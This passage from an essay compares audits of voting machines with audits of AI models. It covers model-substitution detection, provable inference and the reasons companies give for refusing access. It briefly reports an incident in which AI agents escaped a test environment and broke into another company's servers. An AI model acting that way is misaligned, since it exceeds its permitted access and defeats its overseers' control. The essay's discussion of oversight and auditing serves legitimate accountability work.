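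The tester then computes a hash of the program, a short value calculated from the file's contents, using a common method such as SHA-256. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Later, officials copy the program from an installed machine, compute its hash and compare it with the tester's. According to the California Secretary of State, the state's security tests cover both the reference values and the validation of installed software.

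A witnessed build can still go wrong if someone has tampered with the compiler, because it could add instructions that appear nowhere in the source code. The comparison of hashes has more weaknesses:

- If the machine computes its own hash, altered software can report the expected value, so officials need to read the memory with separate equipment.
- The hash covers only the files that officials check, so it could miss a memory-card program like the one the Connecticut team altered.
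- A match is valid only at the time of the check, and an attack like the Princeton team's takes about a minute.

Even a perfect match shows only that the machine runs the reviewed program, including any flaws the reviewers missed.

### Counting the paper

A hand count of paper ballots avoids this problem because it checks the result instead of the program, so officials don't need to know which software a machine ran or whether anyone reviewed it.

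Auditors usually don't have to count every ballot. In one common form of risk-limiting audit for a two-candidate race, they start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the number by 2s for each ballot for the reported winner and by 2(1 − s) for each ballot for the other candidate, where s is the reported winner's share of the vote. They stop when the number reaches 20. If the reported winner did not win, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If the number stays too low, they go on to a full hand count.

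If the reported vote shares are correct, an audit must check about 150 ballots on average to confirm a winner with 60% of the vote, about 610 for one with 55%, and about 15,000 for one with 51%. These figures hardly depend on how many people voted, so an audit checks a small share of the ballots in a large election with a clear winner and a large share in a close local one.

In Humboldt County, California, a citizens' group recounted the November 2008 ballots with software that one of its members had helped to write. They found that Diebold's GEMS software had silently dropped 197 ballots. Trachtenberg reports in *E-VOTE BOMBSHELL* that a state investigation confirmed the finding, and that the GEMS audit log did not record the deletion, so someone relying on the log would have missed it.

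Paper ballots have weaknesses too. Officials have to guard them between the election and the count, and if a machine prints them, voters have to notice any mistakes. Few voters did so in the Georgia studies. Counting the ballots also can't detect a machine that reveals how people voted.

### How a tested AI model can differ from the product

An auditor who tests a model's weights doesn't need a witnessed build, because the developer can put the same weights into the product. But an auditor who has reviewed only the training data and code can't easily check whether they produced those weights, because repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run.

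But an AI product can change in more ways than a voting machine. Evaluators may receive a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) that the developer then trains further. The product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), filters, and tools such as web search. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need to know whether a test used a specially fine-tuned variant. They also want evaluators to keep access to the same model after updates replace it, so that others can repeat the tests.

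A provider can also change the model behind an interface after release. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money by doing this, including using a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, reducing the amount of reasoning and reusing an answer to a similar request. A single answer may not reveal any of these changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns that a copy with less precise weights or further training may be less safe than the original.

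Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, compares AI systems with ordinary software in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). Operating systems now commonly have reproducible builds, which let outsiders repeat the compilation and compare hashes. Outsiders can't yet confirm that the AI system in a published safety assessment is the one they are using.

Companies also use unreleased models internally. The public cannot use these models, so only evaluators with access inside the company can check them.

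### Identifying a model from its answers

An auditor can check a model's identity by comparing its answers with those of an authentic copy. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the auditor sends a prompt to the provider and runs the same prompt many times on the copy, then scores all the answers and notes where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The queries look ordinary, which makes it harder for a provider to spot a test and send only those queries to the genuine model.

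Honest providers make this difficult because they choose different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such differences from a switch of model. It measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the auditor computes the surprisal s, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and subtracts H, the surprisal the model would expect at that point. The score for the whole answer is

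z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most harmless differences. If too many answers still score above 3, the auditor concludes that some of them came from another model.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Zhu and colleagues' rank test, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the main substitutes at that rate.

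With ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the previous release of one model, as served by its developer, when that release supplied a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter. A false-alarm rate of 6.9% is also awkward for continuous monitoring, because an auditor who tested such a service weekly would wrongly accuse it three or four times a year.

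The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the method suits open-weight models that other companies host. An auditor without a closed model's weights could compare the public product's answers with those saved from the evaluation, but a new system prompt or filter could change the answers even if the model stayed the same.

### Signatures and proofs

A provider could instead sign each answer. *verifiable ai inference* (2026) describes a certificate containing the model's name, hashes of the input and output, the time and a signature. This would help if someone tampered with the answer on its way to the user, but the auditor would still have to trust the signer. Song objects that the signer may be the party the auditor suspects.

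The provider could also supply a fingerprint of the model's activations. *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. However, Song points out that such methods require the checker to hold the weights and see the full input. In hardware attestation, a chip measures the software running on it and signs the result. The checker then doesn't need the weights but has to trust the chip's manufacturer and firmware.

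An auditor can check a cryptographic proof without seeing the model's weights or trusting the provider. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to show that a benchmark result came from a particular private model. The main obstacle was speed. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best proofs of this kind were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

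Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. An evaluator who has proofs for the answers in a test can later check whether the public product's answers match the same commitment.

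Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these costs:

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, or 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal use |
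| Send a proof | About 19 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

Proving every answer would take far too much computation for a large service, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If 300 sampled answers all had valid proofs, the auditor could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than 1% of all answers came from another model. At the speed in the table, one H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. The provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor would pick, and the auditor would have to count a missing proof as a failure.

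FlashProve can't yet support such an audit of a typical product. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out long conversations and most work by AI agents (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The commitment covers only the weights, so a valid proof does not show which filters or tools surrounded the model.

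Song criticises FlashProve for proving a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally run models with floating-point numbers. The two can give different answers, so an honest provider may sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the computation the provider actually ran and also covers hidden prompts. But with its default settings, it would accept an answer even if almost half the computation was wrong. Reducing that tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, it has fully proved answers only for much smaller models, and a full proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

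### An AI counterpart of the paper ballot

All these methods check which model produced an answer. With paper ballots, auditors don't need to know which software a voting machine ran, and some AI work can likewise be checked without knowing which model did it. For example, if a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step. A proof that passes is valid whether it came from the tested model, a cheaper substitute or a sabotaged one.

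Anthropic used this approach for FlashProve itself. Constantin reports that the company's model, Claude, helped build the system and that the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check.

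Weaker checks exist for other tasks. A programmer can test AI-written code, but only on some inputs, and a user can check a forecast only once the outcome is known.

Safety auditors have no such check for much of what they want to know. There is no agreed correct answer to a request for personal advice, and instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous if they are accurate. Code that works correctly can still contain a backdoor, just as a voting machine that counts every vote correctly can still reveal who voted for whom. Election officials can also finish an audit before the winner takes office, but an AI agent that sends a message or deletes a file has acted before anyone can check the result.

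## The reasons companies give for refusing access

Voting-machine vendors seldom let outsiders examine their products willingly. Some reviewers bought a surplus machine or worked from leaked code, and others got access through a court order or a state official who could withdraw the product's approval. The vendors' arguments against access also apply to AI developers, sometimes more strongly. Most of these arguments justify conditions on access, such as confidentiality, but not a refusal.

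### Trade secrets and the Sarasota election

In November 2006 Christine Jennings, a Democrat, lost the race for Florida's 13th congressional district by 369 votes. According to IT World Canada, more than 18,000 people who voted in other races had no vote recorded in this one. Most of these "undervotes" came from Sarasota County, which used the iVotronic, a paperless touchscreen machine from ES&S. Jennings and a group of voters sued, and asked for the machine's source code. ES&S's objection amounts to this:

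1. The source code is valuable because competitors can't see it.
2. Showing it to the plaintiffs' experts would destroy that value.
3. Therefore the court should not order ES&S to show it.

Judge William Gary agreed on 29 December 2006, ruling that access would gut ES&S's trade-secret protection and that the plaintiffs' request relied on "nothing more than conjecture" (Friedman, 2006). But the plaintiffs wanted the code so that they could look for evidence. According to the *Voter Plaintiffs' Post-Hearing Brief*, ES&S had itself asked for more time, arguing that only expert testimony could adequately explain what it called its "Secret Code".

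The appeal in *Jennings v. Elections Canvassing Com'n* failed in June 2007. In a one-paragraph opinion, Browning (2007) wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of irreparable harm that would justify stepping in before the end of the trial. The court did not weigh trade secrecy against the need for evidence.

By then, outside experts had read the code. Two weeks before Gary's ruling, the Florida Department of State had commissioned a review led by Florida State University, and the team received the code on the day the contract was signed. *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic* (Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues, 2007) reports that the team got all the access it requested to machines, documents, election officials and engineers. Two ES&S developers spent a day and a half answering questions. When the team asked about the compiler, ES&S supplied a listing of the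 source code side by side with the processor instructions compiled from it.

The eight investigators concluded unanimously that the firmware had not caused or contributed to the undervote. They had listed ways it might have done so, then tried to rule out each one by following the program from startup to the collection of votes. An academic study had found that machines with a certain error message in their logs tended to have more undervotes. Outsiders could not settle what this meant, but Yasinsac and colleagues used the code to trace the message to a bug that did not affect votes and to something poll workers did. They also discussed other explanations for the undervote, including a confusing ballot that put this two-candidate race on the same screen as a race with many more candidates.

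The second premise of ES&S's argument was therefore false. Six of the eight investigators read the code without destroying its value, because their contract kept proprietary details out of the public report. The team put those details in confidential appendices, along with descriptions of faults unrelated to the undervote. Florida State University (2007) says that the state and ES&S received technical descriptions of these faults and recommendations about them.

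ES&S could reply that Jennings's experts would have been working for an opponent in court. But the Florida officials who ran the department were also parties to the lawsuit, so only one side had a code review. A court can bind a party's experts to secrecy with a protective order, as the New Jersey judge did in 2008 over Sequoia's objections.

The contract limited the Florida team to investigating the cause of the undervote, and Yasinsac and colleagues stressed that they were not endorsing the machine. Rubin (2007), in *The FSU report on the ES&S iVotronic used in Sarasota County*, praised the work but noted that the team could analyse only the code that was supposed to be in the machines. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later checked the firmware in a sample of 115 of the county's machines and found the certified version in all of them. By the 3/n rule,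 the office could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.6% of the machines had run anything else.

An AI developer has more to lose than ES&S had. A competitor who obtained a model's weights would have the finished product, and one who learned the training methods could save months of experiments. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. These are good reasons to require confidentiality agreements and to turn away an auditor who is building a rival model, but not to turn away every auditor. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide the results of safety tests, because a competitor gains little from knowing how often a filter fails.

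### Disclosure as help for attackers

The security argument is separate from the commercial one, although vendors often made both at once:

1. Attackers know less about a system than its maker does.
2. An outside review would spread the maker's knowledge.
3. Attackers could use that knowledge to do harm.
4. Therefore the company should keep reviewers out.

For voting machines, the first premise was already weak. Appel bought five machines for $82, and the software copied in Coffee County, Georgia, reached at least ten people. According to Levy's (2007) *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*, Matt Bishop, who led California's 2007 review, told a public hearing that secrecy gives much less protection than people believe. Levy campaigned for election reform and added sarcastic comments to her notes, but she recorded both sides in some detail.

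Auditors can examine a system without publishing its secrets, contrary to the second premise. In California, Secretary of State Debra Bowen held back the source-code reports while her office checked them for sensitive details. When an official at the hearing asked Bishop which attacks could spread beyond one machine, he said he could not answer without revealing confidential findings.

Vendors had a valid objection to publishing code that contained secrets, such as Diebold's built-in encryption key. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A vendor that has broken this rule has a good reason to delay publication until it has repaired the product. But the flaw also gives its customers a good reason to want an outside review, since an attacker might find the key first.

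The argument is much stronger for AI weights. Someone who steals a voting machine's source code still has to reach the machines to exploit the flaws it reveals. With a model's weights, a thief can run the model immediately, train it further to remove its refusals, and pass it on to others. The developer can't recall or repair the copies.

Each additional copy therefore adds risk. Suppose that any organisation holding the weights has a 2% chance of losing them to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. If only the developer has them, the risk is 2%. If four auditors also have copies, the chance of at least one theft is

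1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

or almost 10%, and a small auditor may well have weaker defences than a large developer.

This argument justifies refusing to give auditors copies of a dangerous model's weights, but not refusing white-box tests, which auditors can run through an interface on the developer's own computers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. An auditor with this access could still steal or leak something, so the developer can reasonably check who the auditor is, log the work and ask for a delay before anyone publishes a way around the safeguards. The argument does not apply to models whose weights the developer has already released.

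### Unrealistic laboratory conditions

Vendors objected to California's results on different grounds. They argued that the reviewers had worked without the locks, seals, poll workers and audits that protect machines from attackers in a real election, so their successful attacks did not show that real elections were in danger.

At the hearing on 30 July 2007, Sequoia's representative said that the review showed only what someone could do to computers taken out of their normal setting and "placed almost literally out in the street". He complained that the attackers faced no team of defenders and that the tests assumed insiders had free access to the equipment. One attack relied on a yellow button on Sequoia's touchscreen machine, and he said officials could stop it by sealing the button or placing the machine where poll workers could see it. Hart's representative said that critics held electronic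 systems to an absolute standard while ignoring the weaknesses of paper. Most county election officials who spoke also criticized the review, partly because Bowen had not included them or their procedures in it.

Diebold's representative, reading a colleague's statement, objected that the reviewers had not tested the latest software. When an official asked how different the results would have been, he said he was not sure. The reviewers had tested the version that Californians were allowed to use, since by his account California had not yet certified the newer one.

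Bowen compared the review to a roof inspection, where the owner can put buckets under a leak but the roofer first has to look at the roof without them. Bishop added that California's 58 counties each had their own procedures, more than his teams had time to study, and that even the best procedures are useless if people don't follow them. He also thought the results understated the problems, because the red teams had only five weeks and one ballot box did not arrive until 18 July. All the testers believed they would have found more with more time.

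The source-code reports came out three days later. In *California voting systems code review now released* (2007), Blaze, who led the Sequoia code team, called the criticism of the red teams unfair. He argued that they had succeeded because the machines' built-in protections did not work. His argument addresses the charge that the testers had cheated, but not how often an attack would succeed in a real county.

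Someone would have to study the procedures as well to find that out, as SAIC did in Maryland, where the state's practices often fell short of its own policy. The vendors' objection therefore supports giving reviewers more access, to election offices as well as machines. It's also odd coming from companies that relied on federal certification, because laboratories did that testing too.

AI developers can object in the same way when auditors attack a model without its usual filters or put it in an artificial situation. The objection is sometimes fair, since a model that gives dangerous instructions with its filters off may never do so in the product. But it doesn't justify refusing access, because an auditor can test both versions and describe the conditions next to each result. The developer can help by providing the product as customers use it, with records of how it behaves.

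### Cost, delay and liability

An outside review takes money and staff time. Hart's representative argued that vendors could not pay for reviews, because that would taint the outcome, and that counties could not afford them. He suggested that charities get involved. According to EFF, California instead made vendors pay for the extra vote-count audits it ordered after the review.

Testing cost little compared with what states were spending on voting machines. RABA's attack on Diebold's machines cost Maryland about $75,000, or 0.14% of the more than $55 million it was paying for the equipment. Still, no company can explain its product to every researcher who asks. Cost is a fair reason to limit how many auditors get deep access and to turn down individual requests, as long as some independent auditor has that access.

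Delay is a stronger objection when a system must be ready by a fixed date, such as an election. Bowen regretted how little time she had for her review, which had to finish early because California had moved its presidential primary to February. But refusing access can cause longer delays than a review. The Florida State team finished its review in ten weeks. People For the American Way complained in *Florida Appeals Court Denies Jennings and Voters' Request for Machine's Source Code* that the voters who had sued waited more than five months for the appeal court's ruling on access, while Buchanan was already serving a two-year term.

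Concern about delay can justify a short review of a minor update to an AI system, but not the release of a much more capable model without any review. Developers can let auditors start on an earlier checkpoint while training continues, then have them repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Companies are less likely to mention liability in public. A report that describes a flaw can help injured people prove in court that the company knew about it. Whether this discourages audits depends on the law. Suppose an undiscovered flaw has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. If the company must pay whether or not it knew about the flaw, the flaw costs it $10 million on average, and an audit that finds it may save money. If the company must pay only for flaws it knew about, the undiscovered flaw costs it nothing, and an audit that finds it creates a risk of liability.

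American lawmakers have proposed laws that would change these incentives. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a draft House bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such laws could encourage audits if companies can't escape liability by staying ignorant of their systems' risks.

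A company might refuse an audit because it fears lawsuits, but that fear doesn't give the public a reason to accept the refusal, because flaws in its system can hurt people whether or not anyone has documented them. The fear of lawsuits could justify a legal rule that gives a company credit for promptly fixing the flaws an auditor finds.

### Copyright notices, licences and withdrawal

Vendors also used copyright claims to limit access to information about their machines. In 2003 someone obtained an archive of emails from Diebold's internal network, in which employees discussed problems with the company's voting machines. Two Swarthmore College students posted copies on the web, and a news site hosted through Online Policy Group, a non-profit internet provider, linked to them. Diebold sent the providers notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The law shields a provider from copyright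 claims if it promptly removes the material, so providers have a strong reason to comply before a judge has reviewed the claim.

Online Policy Group and the students sued. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal court held that no reasonable copyright owner could have believed that copyright protected the parts of the archive about possible technical problems. The court therefore found that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and Diebold agreed to pay $125,000. The notices had temporarily made the emails harder to find, but the dispute had also drawn attention to them.

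In December 2005, Diebold withdrew from North Carolina rather than hand over its code. The state had tightened its election law after a voting machine in Carteret County lost more than 4,400 votes in 2004. The new law required vendors to place all the software for their systems in escrow, with a neutral third party, so that authorised people could examine it. Diebold asked a state court to protect it from penalties, arguing that it had no right to hand over software owned by other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows. The court dismissed the case in November 2005. Another vendor, ES&S, stayed and supplied the state's counties.

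Diebold's objection had some merit, since a vendor can't hand over code it doesn't own. Ohio's reviewers ran into a similar problem two years later with libraries that vendors had bought from other companies. But this could only justify an exception for third-party software, and Diebold also withheld its own code. The outcome also showed that North Carolina could insist on access as long as at least one supplier was willing to accept the terms.

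Sequoia cited its contracts instead. After the errors in New Jersey's February 2008 primary, officials in Union County planned to let Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, examine some of their AVC Advantage machines. In March a Sequoia executive warned Felten and Appel by email that the examination would violate the county's licence, and that the company had hired lawyers to stop any unauthorised analysis and would act against publication of the results. The county dropped the plan.

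The two researchers had never signed the licence, so it did not bind them. The threat worked because the licence did bind the county, which had bought the machines but could not freely decide who tested them. Appel got access only after a judge ordered it in the separate lawsuit. A buyer can avoid this by insisting that the contract include the right to commission independent tests.

Copyright law also hindered researchers who owned a machine, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks that protect software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions every three years. One granted in 2015 allowed good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, including voting machines, and took full effect a year later. The 2018 version covered more kinds of device. These exceptions removed one legal threat, but they don't override a contract or give anyone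 access to a machine.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop a tester by closing the tester's account, without needing a copyright notice. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse engineer the model, and red teams do both. The artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned him after he used its service to produce near-copies of film stills.

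This also limits how much a copyright exception can help. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI models. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control over their own services, not from the law on digital locks.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies offer researchers two kinds of "safe harbour". The legal one is a promise not to sue over research done in good faith under agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it. The technical one is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, with independent reviewers or an appeal process to decide who qualifies. Researchers need the technical promise as well because a company can end a study by suspending their accounts, even if it never sues.

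Developers mainly worry that criminals would pretend to be researchers. This worry justifies checking researchers beforehand and excluding people who steal data or harm other users, but not banning all unapproved testing. A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers deeper access, since it protects the black-box tests they can already run.

HackerOne, a company that arranges for outside hackers to report flaws to its clients, published a framework in January 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that it covers people who study safety and other "unexpected" behaviour as well as security. The framework is voluntary, so it helps only with companies that adopt it.

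State legislators have concentrated on developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, compared ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of the bills includes a safe harbour for researchers who use AI models to look for flaws in other systems. This differs from testing the model itself, but a developer's safeguards may treat both as attempted hacking.

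### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors with deeper access depend on a company's staff, who decide what to explain and which records to find. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and two of them said the company had objected to their contacts with outsiders.

The case followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examine internal records of the attack. Two of the dismissed employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was also METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang,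 managed safety programmes.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked.

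OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that all three dismissed employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, so the claim of a connection comes from the former employees. METR declined to comment.

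Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nobody else has confirmed the conversations the former employees describe, and OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusations. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to inform an auditor can still share more than the rules allow. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

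In a joint letter on 8 October, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

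A company is entitled to punish someone who leaks its secrets, even to an auditor. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably withhold anything they're unsure about, and the auditor may never learn that it exists. Written rules on what employees may tell an auditor, agreed before the work begins, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer the auditor's questions.

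## How confidential reviews are set up

When a company lets outsiders examine its secrets, the terms of the review set where they work, which tools they may use, and what they may write down and publish. These terms can determine what the reviewers find. Officials and courts have set them for reviews of voting machines, breath testers, DNA software and cars.

### The review room at Berkeley

The room where eight people read Sequoia's source code in 2007 had a monitored alarm, a safe, and locks that the building's master key didn't open. Blaze and colleagues kept the code on external drives and locked them in the safe whenever they left. The state supplied the computers, which were on a network with no connection to the internet or the rest of the university. Only project members could enter, so nobody cleaned the room during the review. On the last day the team destroyed all the proprietary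 material it had received.

These rules hardly slowed the work. The reviewers could still use debuggers, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, and a shared website for tracking problems. Blaze recalled that the room was windowless and badly ventilated, but he found the flaws "surprisingly" easy to uncover.

The lack of voting machines and a complete set of build tools limited the team more. Withholding those tools did little to protect Sequoia, because the reviewers could already read every line of the source code.

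The team split its report into a public version and a confidential annex. Where a finding depended on a proprietary detail, such as a file name or line number, the public version has a numbered marker that refers to the annex. The public could read what was wrong and what an attacker could do, while Sequoia could look up the exact lines to repair. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Where are the California E-Voting Reports?* (2007), details that would help an attacker went into a private appendix for the Secretary of State and the vendor concerned.

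California's Secretary of State nevertheless held the source-code reports back for another security check. Freedom to Tinker found this explanation "hard to credit", because the reviewers were better qualified than the state's lawyers to decide which details were dangerous. It suspected a political motive, but its only evidence was the delay. Vendors and some county officials criticised the study for ignoring issues that the unreleased reports almost certainly covered, and Blaze couldn't reply until his report came out. The state released it on 2 August, the day before the deadline for deciding whether to keep the machines, but still hadn't published the document reviews.

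The California Secretary of State was more open about its rules, and published the contract, a security plan for each type of review, and a statement by David Wagner, one of the two principal investigators, on protecting security-sensitive information. Publishing such rules does not harm the vendor, and it lets readers judge how far the rules limited the findings.

### New Jersey's protective order

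The New Jersey court first suggested that Andrew Appel briefly visit a warehouse to look at the AVC Advantage. The plaintiffs explained that the work needed a team, a laboratory and several months. Sequoia then joined the case solely to defend its intellectual property, and the parties spent months negotiating a protective order that, according to Appel and colleagues, "equally dissatisfied" them all.

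The order of 20 June 2008 allowed up to nine computer scientists to work for 30 days in a room at the State Police headquarters. They could set up their own offline network and bring in software tools on USB sticks, but they could not copy anything out, which protected the code.

The time limit did more harm, because it forced the team to leave some possible attacks unexplored. The team also lacked the source code for WinEDS, the program that prepares ballots and adds up results, and had only a working copy.

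The hardest dispute was over publication. The order let the team publish its findings, but not Sequoia's trade secrets, 30 days after giving the report to the court. The team delivered the report on 2 September. Three weeks later, Judge Linda Feinberg forbade its release, according to Appel's *Judge Suppresses Report on Voting Machine Security* on Freedom to Tinker. The plaintiffs objected that she had acted without a motion or written arguments from either side.

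Sequoia wanted many paragraphs removed as trade secrets, but the team said the report contained none. The judge withheld four paragraphs and some appendices until she could hold a full hearing, and the rest came out on 17 October, 18 days before the presidential election. Two years later the court allowed the complete text to be released, according to Appel's timeline, *NJ Voting Machines Lawsuit*. The redactions were small, and readers could still get a sense of the flaws they concerned, but a slightly longer delay would have kept the whole report from the public until after the election.

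### Breath testers and DNA software

New Jersey's Supreme Court had dealt with a similar dispute a few months earlier in *State v. Chun* (2008). The case concerned the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester that the state's police used in drunk-driving cases. Its maker, Draeger, at first resisted releasing the source code but eventually let two software firms examine it, one for each side. Draeger's firm was SysTest, which also tested voting machines.

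The reviews found an error that could produce a wrong final reading when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction but accepted the machine as generally reliable, on several conditions. The defendants' firm had also criticised the quality of the programming, but the court did not think this made the readings unreliable. Because both firms had the code, the parties could argue about how much a flaw mattered instead of whether it existed.

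New York City's medical examiner wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to calculate how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. The office used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011 and long refused to give defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the code to the defence in one case, under a protective order. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes left part of the DNA data out of its calculation, which the office had not disclosed.

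Adams found this under a protective order that kept him from telling defendants in other cases that relied on FST. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code. The medical examiner's office defended the program's results. Other researchers could now run FST with and without the undisclosed step to measure the difference. An order that let reviewers report serious errors to a regulator or to other courts would have helped those defendants sooner.

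In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on another DNA program, TrueAllele. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert look at its roughly 170,000 lines of code under supervision and take notes by hand. The expert would have had to accept liability for $1 million if any secrets were disclosed.

Cybergenetics estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Even at 100 lines an hour, which Blaze and colleagues gave as a rough estimate for ideal conditions, one person would need about ten months of full-time reading. It is hard to trace a calculation through a program of that size with handwritten notes, and few academics could risk a million-dollar penalty.

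An appeals court ruled in February 2021 that the defence was entitled to the code and related documents under a protective order. It reasoned that defendants needed an independent way to challenge the program's reliability, and noted that outside reviews of FST and another DNA program had found errors.

The trial court, the Superior Court of New Jersey, set the terms in March in its *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*. Experts could search the code on an offline computer in a secured room, usually at the office of the company's lawyers. The company could watch them, but only to make sure they didn't record or copy anything. The experts could ask for printouts of limited portions for their reports, and had to return or destroy protected material within 60 days of the end of the case. The lawyers could keep an archive copy of the experts' work. The Berkeley team's rules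 have no provision for archive copies.

The order also dealt fairly with two common sources of delay:

- **Choosing experts.** The defence had to disclose each expert's employer, paid work and court testimony from the previous five years. The company then had 14 days to object, and it had to prove that the risk outweighed the defence's need.
- **Labelling secrets.** The order banned blanket claims of confidentiality. If the defence challenged a label and the two sides couldn't agree, the company had to ask the court to uphold it within about three weeks, or the label lapsed.

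Under the second rule, Sequoia would have had to defend each of its claims promptly and could not have relied on a judge to suppress the whole report first.

But the order gave the experts no explicit right to compile the program, run it or bring their own analysis tools. Much of its text comes from a model order for patent lawsuits, where experts often only need to find out whether a program uses a particular method. Someone checking whether a program gives correct answers also has to run it.

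### Toyota's engine software

In 2010 American regulators asked NASA to find out whether faulty electronics could make Toyota cars accelerate by themselves. NASA's engineers used automated tools to examine more than 280,000 lines of code from a 2005 Camry, and also tested cars and components. In February 2011 they said they had found no electronic fault that explained the reported cases of dangerous acceleration, but warned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible.

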